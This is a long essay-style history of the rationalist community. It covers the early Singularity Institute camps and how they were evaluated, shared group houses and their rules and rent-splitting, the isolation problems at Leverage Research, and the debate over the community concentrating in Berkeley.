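| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs)? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |

People gave higher scores to their motivation and to one another's company than to what they had learned. One reader doubted that the scores meant much, because the median answer to almost any such question is around 7. Another asked what evidence the institute had that a Christian retreat could not produce just as easily, since those retreats also send people home happy, full of plans and eager to volunteer.

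The organizers had expected this problem. Before the camp, they gave the participants and a comparison group a long survey about income, happiness, friendships and other signs of success, and planned to repeat it after a year. The comparison group were applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. Salamon said the institute had considered choosing participants at random but had decided to take the people it most wanted. A reader pointed out that this selection could by itself explain a later difference between the groups, as with meetup attendance. Salamon replied that the institute had not selected for room to improve, and that younger applicants, who probably had more of it, were less likely to get in.

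When the institute advertised the 2012 camps, it had not yet begun the follow-up and was waiting to hire an assistant. Individual participants did report changes. One, who had also taught a few sessions, was doing ten hours of research a day instead of five. Another said the rationality sessions had seemed right but had not yet improved their everyday decisions, while the advice on clothes and body language had brought compliments and smiles from strangers.

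Yudkowsky considered the ten-week boot camp less successful than the mini-camp. A participant in the boot camp thought it had attracted younger people with less going on in their lives, and that sharing a crowded house had stopped being fun after a few weeks. One boot camp graduate had since started and closed a small company with others from the camp, and was working on the computer game SimCity. A commenter pointed out that a cramped house might explain why people enjoyed the summer less, but not why they would learn less in ten weeks than in one. The commenter suspected the institute was measuring how "awesome" everyone had found the camps.

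The organizers chose some participants for the summer 2012 workshops at random. They surveyed both the applicants they admitted and those they turned away, before the workshops and again about a year later, and also asked the applicants' friends about them. A staff member later acknowledged that the organizers should have shared the results as soon as they had them.

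## How did the shared houses work, and what went wrong in them?

Rationalists also rented houses together without help from the Singularity Institute. Residents seldom wrote about these houses except to announce a party or give advice on chores, so much less evidence survives about them than about the institute's houses. For most of them, nobody recorded when the first residents moved in, who they were or why they left.

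### The houses

The earliest private house with a known date is Tortuga, in Mountain View, where Shannon Friedman hosted a meetup on February 26, 2011. *South Bay Less Wrong Meetup Saturday Feb 26th* describes it as a "planned community founded by Patri Friedman" but does not give the founding year. Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, also started the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build self-governing colonies at sea. When Tortuga began to host the Thursday meetups that Sloan announced in March, guests had to request an invitation through a mailing list. The hosts asked them to be ready to share something they were consistently irrational about. They also encouraged paleo food, which excludes grains and beans, but one reader saw no reason for this and thought people at a LessWrong meetup should at least be able to discuss snacks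 rationally.

Zendo, a house in Berkeley, hosted a board game night on September 5, 2012, according to *Meetup : Berkeley meetup* (2012). The following June, Nisan announced another there in *Meetup : Berkeley* (2013). By then the house had 19 games, including Zendo, the rule-guessing game that the Washington group played.

Milvia House, also in Berkeley, may be known only from a spreadsheet its residents used to divide the rent, which a commenter shared. Godric's Hollow, named after a village in the Harry Potter books, was a Berkeley building whose four apartments rationalists took over one at a time. Comments on *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe* (Alicorn, 2017) describe how they did it. One commenter thought it had helped a lot that the landlord knew some of the tenants and was a fan of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, which would be hard to arrange on purpose. Another replied that most landlords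 like to rent to the friends of good tenants, because people who live near their friends are less likely to move out.

The best-documented private house is Highgarden, in Brooklyn. In 2013, eight members of the New York group moved into the 5,500-square-foot building, which had secret doors, according to *Megameetup on December 13-15th, NYC* (2013). They hoped to make it "a genuine rationality community center". The first floor, about 1,800 square feet, had sliding doors that let them use it as one large room for meetups or as four smaller ones. The rest of the house had about 460 square feet per resident. They held self-improvement meetups every other Sunday and offered out-of-town visitors a place to sleep on the weekend of the winter solstice.

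Winterfell, an earlier New York house, had also hosted the winter gathering, in 2012. *NYC Winter Megameetup, Event RSVPs* (2012) advised guests to bring sleeping bags because the house had plenty of floor space but possibly not enough mattresses. Highgarden hosted the gathering again in 2014. It was unavailable in 2016, so people met in a shopping mall. *On The Rationalist Megameetup* (Screwtape, 2024) called this much less satisfying.

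The residents of another Berkeley house advertised for housemates who might like a pet slime mold. Sixteen people were to share eight bedrooms, four bathrooms and two kitchens. Rent was $500 to $1,600 depending on the room, plus about $150 for expenses. The residents promised potluck dinners, "random rituals" and the company of people aged 20 to 35 who were interested in existential risk. One resident signed the advertisement as Elizabeth, "chief", but it doesn't include the year or the name of the house.

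Most houses were probably smaller. In 2017, one Bay Area member described the usual arrangement as three to five people in their twenties or early thirties, each with their own bedroom or sharing one with a partner. Another local rationalist was surprised to hear that group houses were common. There were also houses in Boston, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a New York Times article. In Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism had houses for its interns, and someone who stayed in them for six weeks found them like any other shared house but with more conversations about philosophy.

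### Renting Zendo

In *Tips for Starting Group Houses*, one of Zendo's founders explained how the group found its house. Good places in Berkeley sometimes went in a single day, so the founder set up alerts on a rental website, phoned within an hour of the listing and went to see the property manager right away. While they were talking, somebody else offered the manager a down payment. The founder believed the group got the house because they could hand over completed applications and credit reports on the spot. The house cost about $200 to $300 less per room than similar places nearby.

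Zendo's founder thought most people who plan to live together fail because they want different things and don't realize it. If one person wants a pretty house and another wants a cheap one, each will reject whatever the other finds. The founder asked the others to help pay for a maid and a hot tub and to keep a paleo kitchen, and they agreed.

Another reader thought a house needed a way to settle disputes as well as an initial agreement, because somebody would eventually fall short of the agreement or turn out to have understood it differently. The founder replied with the example of the hot tub. Before buying it, the founder had given everyone a detailed list of costs with a margin for surprises, but it cost quite a bit more. The founder asked whether the others would accept the increase, then asked for the most each was willing to spend, to avoid having to ask again. The final cost was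 below that limit.

The founder also recommended making some payments voluntary, so that one unwilling person couldn't block a project. This is sensible for something like a hot tub, which a house can do without if contributions fall short, but it would be risky for electricity, which everyone would keep using whether or not they contributed.

### House rules

In August 2013, readers in London who were thinking of renting one or more houses asked what they could learn from existing ones. Their discussion, *Rationalist households* (2013), contains most of the surviving advice on how to run a house. Several respondents drew on shared homes in general, and few said how their advice had worked in a house full of rationalists.

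The longest answer came from a commenter who had discussed the pitfalls of group living at length on the London mailing list. They thought living together was fairly easy for up to three people and much harder beyond that. Three people make only three pairs who can annoy each other, while Highgarden's eight residents made 28. Others thought three was a bad number, because one person can feel left out and the house may not be interesting enough to stay home for. One of them believed a house could grow to about 12 if it had a chore wheel and everyone felt free to ask anyone else for help with a chore.

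The London commenter had noticed that arguments usually start when people's sense of what is fair differs from what they agreed to. They recommended writing down every official agreement and setting a date to renegotiate it. A resident who thinks a rule is unfair can then wait for the review instead of quietly ignoring the rule. The commenter also recommended a regular meeting, perhaps on the first Monday of each month, to discuss repairs, expenses and upcoming visitors. A second commenter thought houses should meet at least every two weeks, because people find it easier to raise a small complaint at a meeting where everyone expects complaints.

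In New York, Ryan had believed that friendship held his group together. The London commenter thought that people who live together rely on friendship too much. Some of the commenter's best domestic relationships had been "mercenary convenience arrangements with relative strangers", in which nobody had to prove what a good friend they were by doing the dishes. The two views are compatible, since housemates, unlike friends at a meetup, have to keep sharing a space after the evening ends.

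The same commenter said that most disputes between otherwise civilized housemates are about cleaning. Another reader had never noticed his bathroom getting dirty, but the friend he shared it with was going crazy and always ended up cleaning it. The reader suggested that housemates could use Beeminder, which charges people money when they miss their goals. The London commenter doubted that everyone in a house would agree to that and preferred to hire a cleaner. Hiring a cleaner also gets around the two friends' disagreement about when a bathroom is dirty, which Beeminder doesn't.

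A third possibility was a market in chores. One commenter and some friends had written a web application for this and used it for about seven months. The commenter said schedules sort of worked, but a market made it easier to give people the chores they disliked least. In a simple version, everyone has to earn the same number of points each month, and a neglected chore becomes worth more points until somebody decides to do it. Someone who doesn't mind scrubbing pans can then avoid vacuuming. The commenter, who was also advertising the software, said the house had been extraordinarily efficient at providing meals and staying clean. But the house also used shared grocery lists, whiteboards and regular meetings, so it is hard to know how much the market contributed.

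Several people warned against complicated debts. Suppose Ann pays $120 for electricity, Ben pays $60 for the internet and Cal pays $30 for cleaning supplies, and they split everything equally. If they settle each bill separately, they make six payments. If they add up the bills first, each person's share is $70, and they need only two payments, $10 from Ben to Ann and $40 from Cal to Ann. Commenters recommended using software for this instead of keeping a table by hand.

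The person who shared Milvia's spreadsheet thought every house needed "at least one hero" to find the place, collect the rent, hire a maid and make sure meetings happened, and that the others should compensate this person with lower rent. Someone else had never found a manager necessary and thought regular meetings would be enough, but could imagine everyone in a large house assuming that somebody else knew better how to do a job. Another suggestion was to give the work to whoever paid the most rent, since they had the most at stake.

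One commenter recommended *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay Jo Freeman wrote for feminist groups in the early 1970s. It describes the mistake of assuming that everyone in a group has the same goals and skills, and that the group therefore needs no formal way to make decisions. The commenter thought clever people were especially prone to this mistake, and added that a household also needs a formal way to make somebody leave. Yudkowsky had urged the New York group to plan for this in 2011, but it is much harder to remove someone you live with.

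The London plan stalled because it had no one to lead it. The organizer became busy at a university outside the city about a month after starting the discussion, and later suggested that someone who lived in London permanently should take over. Another group struggled to find a time when everyone could move. Ten of its 15 members already lived within walking distance of one another, but their leases ended in different months, and one was waiting to sell a house. They did not expect to move in together for about a year.

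### How Milvia House divided the rent

Milvia's spreadsheet started with the floor area of each bedroom. It then added a charge for the common space, which was higher for a room with more than one occupant, and allowed the residents to adjust the rent of any room. The commenter described the method only in words, so the following formula is a reconstruction:

rent = R × [(1 − c) × room area / total room area + c × occupants / all occupants] + adjustment

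Here R is the rent for the whole house and c is the fraction of it that pays for common space. As an invented example, suppose R is $4,000, c is 0.4, and the bedrooms are 200, 150, 150 and 100 square feet. Two people share the largest bedroom, so the house has five residents.

Common space accounts for 40% of the $4,000 rent, or $1,600, which is $320 for each of the five residents. The remaining $2,400 covers 600 square feet of bedrooms at $4 per square foot. The two people in the largest room together pay $800 for the bedroom and $640 for the common space, a total of $1,440. The people in the medium-sized rooms each pay $600 plus $320, or $920, and the person in the smallest room pays $400 plus $320, or $720.

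The residents still have to agree on c, and it makes a considerable difference.

| Room | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sq ft, two people | $1,333 | $1,440 | $1,600 |
| 150 sq ft, one person | $1,000 | $920 | $800 |
| 150 sq ft, one person | $1,000 | $920 | $800 |
| 100 sq ft, one person | $667 | $720 | $800 |

If c is 0, people pay only for their bedrooms. If c is 1, everyone pays the same amount. People with small or shared rooms pay less when c is low, while someone with a medium-sized room to themselves pays less when c is high. Housemates would be wise to choose c before deciding who gets which room.

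The adjustments have to add up to zero so that the total rent stays the same. If the person in the smallest room manages the house in return for $100 off, that person pays $620 and each of the other four residents pays $25 more. If two residents want the same room, they can also bid for it. Whoever accepts the larger increase gets the room, and the others' rents fall by the same total.

The formula doesn't account for income. Alicorn's husband could afford their house by himself, so the couple could choose roommates for their "charming company" or their help with the children, whether or not those roommates had any money. That arrangement is generous, but it depends on one person staying well paid and willing to cover the housing costs.

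### Unpaid rent and breakups

A house manager who collects the rent risks not being paid. In an update to a post-mortem of *The Craft and the Community*, Yudkowsky's 2009 series, the organizer of a later house in Manchester, England, reported that housemates had left without notice, owing the organizer about £3,000 in rent and bills. The organizer called this a "classic irrational rationalist attractor" and thought the local community was doomed, because nobody would want to join a project in which people could leave without paying their debts.

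This account comes from one angry creditor, and other houses may have done much better. When someone later suggested that half of all rationalist houses fall apart because of conflict, a commenter who knew many of them strongly disagreed. In their experience, a conflict usually ended with one person moving out, and many houses closed amicably because young single people's lives keep changing. The commenter could think of only one public story about a house that ended badly. But housemates who have fallen out have good reasons not to publish the details, particularly when they still see one another at parties, so the public stories probably understate how many houses ended badly.

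### Children

By 2017, some members were outgrowing group houses. Alicorn and her husband had four bedrooms and liked having roommates, but three children with their own rooms would leave no space for them. Some of the friends they wanted to live near did not want to live with a small child. She proposed a "baugruppe", a German word that she used for something between a dormitory and a street full of friends. It would have private homes for 10 to 20 adults, close enough together for neighbors to feed one another and help with the children.

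She worried about how such a large group would handle guests. Residents should not have to ask a dozen people before letting a brother sleep on the couch, but they also needed to be able to expel a "missing stair", a person insiders know is dangerous and work around without warning newcomers.

Dozens of people said they were interested. One commenter, who had spent a while trying to build a similar community, said it was tremendously hard. The commenter thought US fair housing law would prevent the group from choosing who bought separate apartments in a building. Others replied that the law forbids discrimination only on certain grounds, such as race, and that not being a rationalist isn't one of them. Someone suggested paying a lawyer.

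A parent in the community wrote that only some of the friends who had promised to stay close did so after the children arrived. Parents turned down a dozen invitations because of bedtimes, and then the invitations stopped. The writer advised friends to keep inviting parents anyway, and to visit at nine in the evening.

### Newcomers

People who had just arrived in Berkeley could have trouble getting invited to the houses, although some were fairly open in the early years. Zendo held board game nights for anyone who phoned or checked the mailing list for directions. In 2012 Shannon Friedman, by then living in a shared house in Berkeley, offered her spare room to rationalist women who got things done. *Berkeley visit report* describes a visit by two people, one of whom had answered the offer and talked with Friedman by video beforehand. Friedman enjoyed introducing people, and in four days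 the visitors met Yudkowsky as well as the director of the Singularity Institute and a member of CFAR's staff. They also went to a housewarming party in San Francisco. A stranger without such a host would have found it hard to meet so many people so quickly.

The problem seems to have become worse as more of the community's social life moved into private homes. In 2017 a member who had lived in Berkeley group houses since 2015 joined a committee to welcome newcomers. Many newcomers asked how to get involved, but the member could only tell them that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events, and offer to meet them first to be able to vouch for them. They rarely accepted, and the member generally never heard from them again. Many established members, including this one, were lonely too, and people had been talking publicly about loneliness in the community since at least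 the winter solstice of 2014.

The member first thought of buying a disused church. In March 2018 they instead rented the ground floor of a building in Berkeley for $4,500 a month and opened the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. A group house called Event Horizon was on the floor above. Before then, CFAR had lent the member its office for weekly effective altruism meetups, but guests had to get past a locked door, a locked elevator and a gate that was sometimes locked.

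Anyone could come to REACH to work, attend an event or borrow a book, and visitors could stay in its two guest rooms. During one week in April the founder counted about 50 guests, perhaps counting some of them twice and missing others. The weekly meetups drew 10 to 25 people, and game days closer to 40. By May the guest rooms were occupied 75 to 80% of the time.

Money was a constant problem. The founder paid for the first two months, and a grant application failed, partly because the new meetup had no track record. Within about two weeks, an online appeal brought in $2,500 a month, which barely covered the rent when combined with other donations and payments from overnight guests. In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000. The founder had also taken a part-time job, which left less time to run the place.

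These figures come from a report the founder wrote while asking for donations. Most of the feedback in it is positive, but the founder had asked people to send harsh criticism privately. REACH did not do much for parents because the space was noisy. It also could not get anyone invited to a private party, but it gave newcomers a place to meet people who might invite them.

### Isolation

The most serious failures happened in groups that cut themselves off from everyone else. Ozy Brennan, an animal welfare researcher and community member, interviewed ten people for a 2025 article in Asterisk. They were connected with various groups, including some that had gone badly wrong. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They probably told Brennan things they would not have told a stranger, but Brennan was also writing about friends and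 considered the community as a whole "remarkably functional".

The clearest example of shared housing going wrong is Leverage Research, an independent organization that tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. In 2013 its headquarters was a group house in Oakland where its staff lived, and it hosted the first international Effective Altruism summit there, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*. Brennan thought living together had seemed like a reasonable way to save money. Leverage also provided the staff's meals and transportation and handled their mail. They mostly socialized and dated within the group. When Leverage's intense psychological sessions brought on a mental health crisis, it also looked after the person in crisis.

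Together, these arrangements meant that many researchers depended on one organization for their work, home, friends, romance and therapy, and lost touch with people outside it, though each arrangement could seem kind or convenient. Some felt helpless when they left. Brennan quotes another community member, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who said that people's experiences in the same organization often depend on whether they feel secure enough to object or leave. A Leverage researcher who quarreled with a housemate might have risked losing a job and most of their friendships as well as a room.

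Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse. Leverage had a poor reputation among them, so its researchers had to defend their work whenever they made small talk about it at parties, and they went to fewer parties as a result. Leverage's research groups also kept their work secret from each other, so the groups that were doing well could not notice and challenge what was happening in the others. Some researchers had begun to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that they thought could pass from one person to another, and over time many came to take the occult more literally. Eventually people had to work around each other's beliefs about demons even to decide whose turn it was to get groceries.

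Shared housing alone cannot explain what went wrong. Leverage's researchers all lived together, but some of its research groups stayed basically normal to the end, especially those with a practical goal, such as developing a cryptocurrency. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought strange beliefs were the main cause of the trouble in the groups they had known and that isolation had made it worse. Brennan agreed that isolation has this effect, because it removes the people who might say an idea is absurd. If someone lives with four people who believe something and never meets a critic, it can seem as though everyone believes it.

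Brennan's counterexample is the Singularity Institute's house on Benton Street, whose residents also got their housing, friends and sense of purpose from one organization. Mike Blume recalled getting out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it, though he also thought people burn out if they live like that for long. But Brennan believed the community had helped Blume learn real skills, become less depressed and reach a more stable place. Blume now works as a programmer, and having skills he could use elsewhere would have made leaving easier. He is one of the house's success stories, and he was recalling events from about 15 years earlier.

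Brennan also asked people what they had done all day. Those from Benton Street and similar groups mentioned games, writing and once scrambling about 30 eggs in a wok. People in or close to the harmful groups described endless talk about psychology and each other. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant that a person was planning to let down their comrades. Brennan thought that five hours of discussing everyone's feelings could make any conflict, however small, seem both profoundly important and impossible to solve.

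Brennan advised people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be careful about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. One interviewee judged whether a project was a cult by whether its members regularly left the house. A Highgarden resident with a job elsewhere in New York would have met that standard. Brennan's advice is harder to follow for someone who has just moved to an expensive city and whose only offer of a room comes from the group they work for.

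One interviewee thought the early community had been more willing to help people who were struggling. In this account, members later became capable and independent and preferred the company of people like themselves, and struggling newcomers became easy for anyone who offered help to exploit. Brennan was not sure, because the early community had its own failures and the present one still supports many people in difficulty. Brennan recommended staying in touch with a friend who joins a group that seems to be going wrong, and having ordinary conversations without making the friend defend the group.

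## Why did the community gather in Berkeley, and what did other cities lose?

Most of the Bay Area houses that residents wrote about were in Berkeley, but the Singularity Institute's was in Santa Clara, about 40 miles south. On November 9, Jasen Murray announced in *Bye Bye Benton* (2010) that the institute was moving its Visiting Fellows program to "a larger and more permanent location in Berkeley". The arrangements weren't final, but November would be the last month at the Benton Street house either way. Murray invited readers to a farewell party that Saturday. One commenter congratulated the institute on leaving Santa Clara, and Lucas Sloan, who ran the Berkeley meetup, asked for a ride.

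Murray did not explain why he and his colleagues had chosen Berkeley, but the institute had moved closer to its supporters before. In *The SF Bay Area*, a page on the community's wiki, Ruby quotes an old notice from the institute saying that it moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 to be in better contact with donors and to find staff. By the autumn of 2010 it had supporters in Berkeley too. Sloan's meetup had grown from 7 people to about 20 before Murray's announcement, so the institute was joining an existing group of readers.

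The institute took more than two and a half years to settle in Berkeley. In February 2011, after a winter in temporary quarters, the staff told Karnofsky that they were thinking of upgrading their living and working spaces. They spent that summer on Shattuck Avenue. By early 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, was sharing a "much-too-small office" on the outskirts of the city with CFAR, the workshop nonprofit. At the end of June the two organizations took over the third floor of a downtown building.

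MIRI (2013) liked its new office for several reasons. It was half a block from a train station and two blocks from the University of California, where the staff hoped to get to know professors and students. MIRI noted that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic. Sharing with CFAR also let either organization use the other's rooms when it held a workshop. These are good reasons to rent an office downtown, but MIRI gave them after two years in the city, so they may have had little to do with the original choice of Berkeley.

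MIRI gave most of the credit for the office to Louie Helm, its deputy director, who had once lived in the Santa Clara house.

### Jobs, people and houses

A community in one city can grow through a feedback loop. A few people who move there for jobs can rent a house together, which gives the next person to arrive somewhere to sleep and friends nearby. Once enough members live in the city, anyone starting an organization has a reason to start it there, and that creates more jobs.

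Several people did move for jobs. Murray had left New York in 2010 to run the fellows program, then in Santa Clara. Julia Galef, who hosted the podcast Rationally Speaking, moved from New York to Berkeley in 2012 to help found CFAR, according to the magazine profile *58 minutes with Julia Galef*. Luke Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April 2011 and was the institute's executive director by the end of the year. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled that he had wanted the institute to publish in mainstream journals and began to doubt this was worth the effort only after he arrived.

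But there were very few of these jobs. The institute had seven staff members in December 2011 and an annual payroll of about $350,000, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011). Even if all seven had gone to a Berkeley meetup of 40 people that year, they would have been less than a fifth of the crowd. Most of the others must have worked or studied elsewhere, many probably at the region's software companies. The institute's jobs mattered mainly because of who took them, since a group in another city could lose its organizer to a single job offer.

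The link between jobs and moves is clearer a few years later. The LessWrong contributor Vaniver moved to the Bay Area in October 2016 to work for MIRI, and wrote that only a job at an organization like that would have been reason enough to move. New York also lost people when jobs there disappeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had run one of the city's three groups, said that New York lost several important members because MetaMed, a medical research company, failed.

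Raymond Arnold, who started New York's winter solstice celebration, gave a different reason for moving. In 2017, while driving across the country to Berkeley, he wrote that whenever he visited he felt "a palpable buzz in the air", a shared assumption that saving the world was a normal thing to try, and that this had changed his life. He was moving because of the people already there, which fits the feedback explanation.

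The number of houses grew with the number of people. Mingyuan, a MIRI employee who had helped compile the community's index of local groups, counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco before the pandemic. In *Location discussion takeaways*, written in late 2020, she assumed that each house had five residents and that half the community lived in one. That makes 190 people in houses and 380 in total, which she gave as "at least 400". The total would be 570 if a third of the community lived in group houses, and 285 if two-thirds did. Mingyuan thought her figure was probably low, because the 2019 winter solstice celebration had sold nearly 300 tickets.

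Scott Alexander's move is an example of how houses help the next arrival. In July 2017 he wrote on his blog that Ward Street was quickly becoming the center of the Berkeley community, and that he would stay there when he first got to California. He also advertised a three-bedroom house on the street for $4,100 a month, hoping that more members would live near one another.

That comes to about $1,370 a bedroom, so living in Berkeley wasn't cheap, even though these houses made it easier to find a room and friends. In 2020 two AI safety researchers were offering a room in Reno, Nevada, for $400. Another researcher had left the Bay Area for Las Vegas and found an apartment with 50% more space at roughly half the rent.

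### The other side of the bay

*PSA*, a post written after the pandemic began, warned people moving to "the Bay Area" for the community that it was really in Berkeley and neighboring Oakland. The writer had lived in San Francisco and found that it lost members to Berkeley just as New York did, or faster, because the move was much easier. The 45-minute train ride to Berkeley was enough to keep people from going to events. Some members who worked in San Francisco or Silicon Valley put up with awful commutes to live near their friends. A surprising number of others avoided this because they worked for nonprofits in the East Bay.

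A commenter who had lived in all three cities roughly agreed. Even in downtown Oakland, this person could no longer walk to friends' houses and ran into fewer of them on the street. Another commenter preferred San Francisco because the big AI companies were there and people outside the community seemed more ambitious. This commenter thought the South Bay, which still had its own weekly meetup in 2011, had lost almost everyone interesting.

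The benefits of a larger community depend on what a person wants from it. A member in Portland, Oregon, was happy with about 20 regulars and doubted that 200 would be much better, except for dating and finding work. Someone in Berkeley replied that a large community can have a choir and songs that everyone knows. It also gives choosy people more chances to find friends and partners.

### A haven or a workshop?

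By 2017 some members were asking what the people in Berkeley were accomplishing. Sarah Constantin, who lived there on a street with friends as neighbors, wrote in *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017) that the community's core value in practice was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She meant this as praise. She wanted to live and raise children in such a place, and she was proud of its shared houses and early attempts at mutual aid. But she thought the community was bad at projects meant to achieve something in the outside world.

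Constantin argued that a project needs to reject people who can't do the work, while a home has to take people in, so an organization that tries to be both will probably do at least one badly. She advised members to look after one another in Berkeley and pursue their larger ambitions with whoever was best at the job. She worked for a drug development company, which needed good biologists, whoever their friends were. She thought AI research should be the same, because recruiting mainly from one social circle doesn't help find the best computer scientists.

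This was nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's 2009 advice to form communities around useful work. Constantin was writing with eight more years of experience, but she didn't examine any project that had failed. She also had to correct her claim that members did no better than other educated people on a test of cognitive bias, after remembering the better results from LessWrong's 2012 survey.

Mowshowitz found Constantin's description alarming. In *What is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture?* (2017), he used the investor Paul Graham's idea that every great city sends its residents a message. New York's is that you should be richer, and Berkeley's is that "you should live better". Mowshowitz feared that people who had come to save the world were learning to live pleasantly instead. "The rationalists took on Berkeley, and Berkeley won," he wrote. He still lived in New York, and he acknowledged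 that people in Berkeley could better judge whether Constantin was right.

A commenter had told Constantin that the Sequences and shared thinking tools held the community together, and that tolerance for odd people followed from these. She answered that this might have been true "in 2012 or so". If she was right, the change came after the first meetups and houses had started. The buzz Arnold felt is evidence against her, but he was a visitor, and Constantin knew what Berkeley was ordinarily like.

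### What other cities lost

Mowshowitz also accused Berkeley of "hollowing out and devastating" groups elsewhere. He thought people felt free to abandon their local groups because they had come to believe that those groups existed to supply Berkeley. Most of the leading members who had started in New York now lived in Berkeley, he said, and their departure had made the New York group "outright collapse for years". It had recovered, but two more important members had just left, and the group had nearly lost its only shared space as a result.

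The rest of the evidence about New York is less bleak. Members set up Highgarden in 2013, and according to LessWrong's wiki, the weekly meetups still drew 7 to 15 people in November 2017, the month of Mowshowitz's essay. But Mowshowitz may have meant that the group had lost the people who made it worth attending, which attendance figures can't show.

In 2018 Evan Gaensbauer, the Vancouver organizer, compared New York with other cities in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*. He argued that groups were sending their best members to Berkeley faster than they could train new ones. Suppose, for example, that each year a group gains four committed members and loses a fifth of its membership. It will settle at 20 people, because a fifth of 20 is four. If Berkeley's pull doubles the loss rate to two-fifths, the group will shrink to 10. It won't disappear unless the people who leave are the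 ones who recruited new members.

Melbourne had one of the strongest groups outside the Bay Area, with its own nonprofits, startups and shared houses, until most of its core members left for the Bay Area at about the same time. Gaensbauer recalled from a discussion with Helen Toner that she had been uneasy about a whole generation leaving at once. The city's effective altruists became more active around then, and he believed that Melbourne had recovered, which he considered a lucky exception.

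Gaensbauer wrote that Seattle had lost at least half a dozen members in less than two years, including organizers, and that its reading group had stopped meeting regularly for over a year. The reading group's founder replied that, as far as they knew, it had never taken a significant break, and that Seattle now had several rationalist houses. Gaensbauer thanked them and edited the post. He had asked members in Seattle and Melbourne to correct him, and the stories from cities where nobody did may also contain mistakes.

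Vancouver lost fewer people because Canadians had trouble getting permission to live in the United States, but its members became discouraged. Several went to CFAR workshops, came home amazed, and decided that nothing so good was possible in Vancouver. They recovered only after they concluded from the arguments of 2017 that Berkeley's community was not perfectly run.

The commenter who hosted New York's meetups at home wrote that building a group anywhere but Berkeley felt pointless, since committed members would probably move there soon, and that it was very hard to keep losing friends. Mowshowitz said that people were still trying to recruit him and his wife, most recently the day before. He said he would have put more work into New York if he had known how to stop Berkeley from taking the results.

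Another New York member had come back from a CFAR event that March determined to improve the Tuesday meetups. Since then the group had met several new people, found a penthouse to meet in and hosted a famous writer. This member thought people could benefit from a good local group by the following week, even if some of their friends later moved away. The member's wife and several of the member's best friends had come to New York from the Bay Area, and nobody complained that New York was taking people from California.

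Another person objected to the word "raiding" because people who move have made their own decision. That's true, but a move that is good for the person can still hurt those left behind, particularly if that person was the organizer. Gaensbauer didn't think anyone in Berkeley had planned to harm other groups. He also blamed effective altruism, which had drawn members away from rationalist groups in Vancouver and elsewhere without anyone having to leave town.

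Two commenters disagreed about whether Berkeley was too dominant. One thought the sizes of a healthy movement's groups should follow a power law. In a simple version, the second-largest group is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. This commenter believed the rationalists had one or two giant hubs, many tiny groups, and too little in between. The other pointed to a survey of effective altruists, whose hubs were fairly even in size. If a power law was the goal, those figures might even be an argument for more concentration. The first commenter accepted the figures but replied that a survey counts a casual member and an organizer equally, so a city could lose the few people its group depended on and hardly shrink in the data.

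### Why leaving was so hard

By September 2020 the pandemic had made it easier for the community to leave Berkeley, because many houses there had emptied or closed and many people could work from anywhere. In *The rationalist community's location problem*, mingyuan asked readers where everyone should go. She wrote that people had complained about Berkeley ever since the first rationalists settled there but had never agreed on an alternative. Her list of popular suggestions included a castle and "Wherever the speaker is from", as well as New York, Oxford and Prague.

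Even if people in Berkeley had agreed on another city, somebody would have had to move first. Those who lived in Berkeley to be near other rationalists would lose that by leaving alone, however much they disliked the rent. So hundreds of people could all prefer another city and still stay in Berkeley, unless they trusted one another to move at about the same time.

Alexander thought the Bay Area was a terrible place to live in many ways, and was sure the rationalists already there would be happier somewhere else. But he defended it as a place to get things done. He argued that MIRI could more easily persuade a top programmer to move there than to Montevideo or Blackpool, and that someone who only occasionally read LessWrong was more likely to live there already. Another commenter estimated that most software engineers in the community would take a 70% pay cut if they moved to Berlin. One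 reader objected that if the only hub adopted a dangerous idea or bad habits, the whole community would suffer, as the isolated groups that went wrong had shown on a small scale.

MIRI itself was considering a move, mainly to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. When mingyuan and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. She recommended staying, although she thought she disliked the Bay Area more than most members did. If she could have moved everyone anywhere, she would have chosen Oxford. If they had to leave California, she preferred Boston, where people could find work.

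She worried that the community might not survive without Berkeley. Oliver Habryka, who helped revive LessWrong, suspected that it would hardly have existed without a hub there. Vaniver doubted this and thought that groups in Boston, Seattle and New York might have been healthier if they had kept their members. The revival supports both views. Vaniver had prepared for it while living in Austin and flying to reunions, but Habryka firmly committed to it only around the time of a New Year's party, when both were living in the Bay Area.

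MIRI kept looking, and by mid-2021 its favorites were Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, an hour by train from New York City. In the comments on *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, an employee of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned that both were too far from a big city for couples who needed two jobs. One person who expected to move with MIRI estimated a 40% chance that dark winters would make them give up on living near Seattle within two years, while someone else loved overcast days and found long stretches of sunshine oppressive.

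In the end MIRI stayed in Berkeley. Its staff had become less sure of their research strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about what the organization would look like in two or five years. They planned to rely less on the Berkeley office and let some employees work elsewhere. In 2010 the institute had given up its house before choosing another.

### Conferences and everyday life

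Gaensbauer suggested that people overestimated Berkeley partly because they mostly visited for workshops, reunions and conferences. A Berkeley resident told him that people there also felt low after a CFAR workshop, and that the thriving community he imagined existed only at the workshops. Another commenter thought any good workshop or summer camp had this effect.

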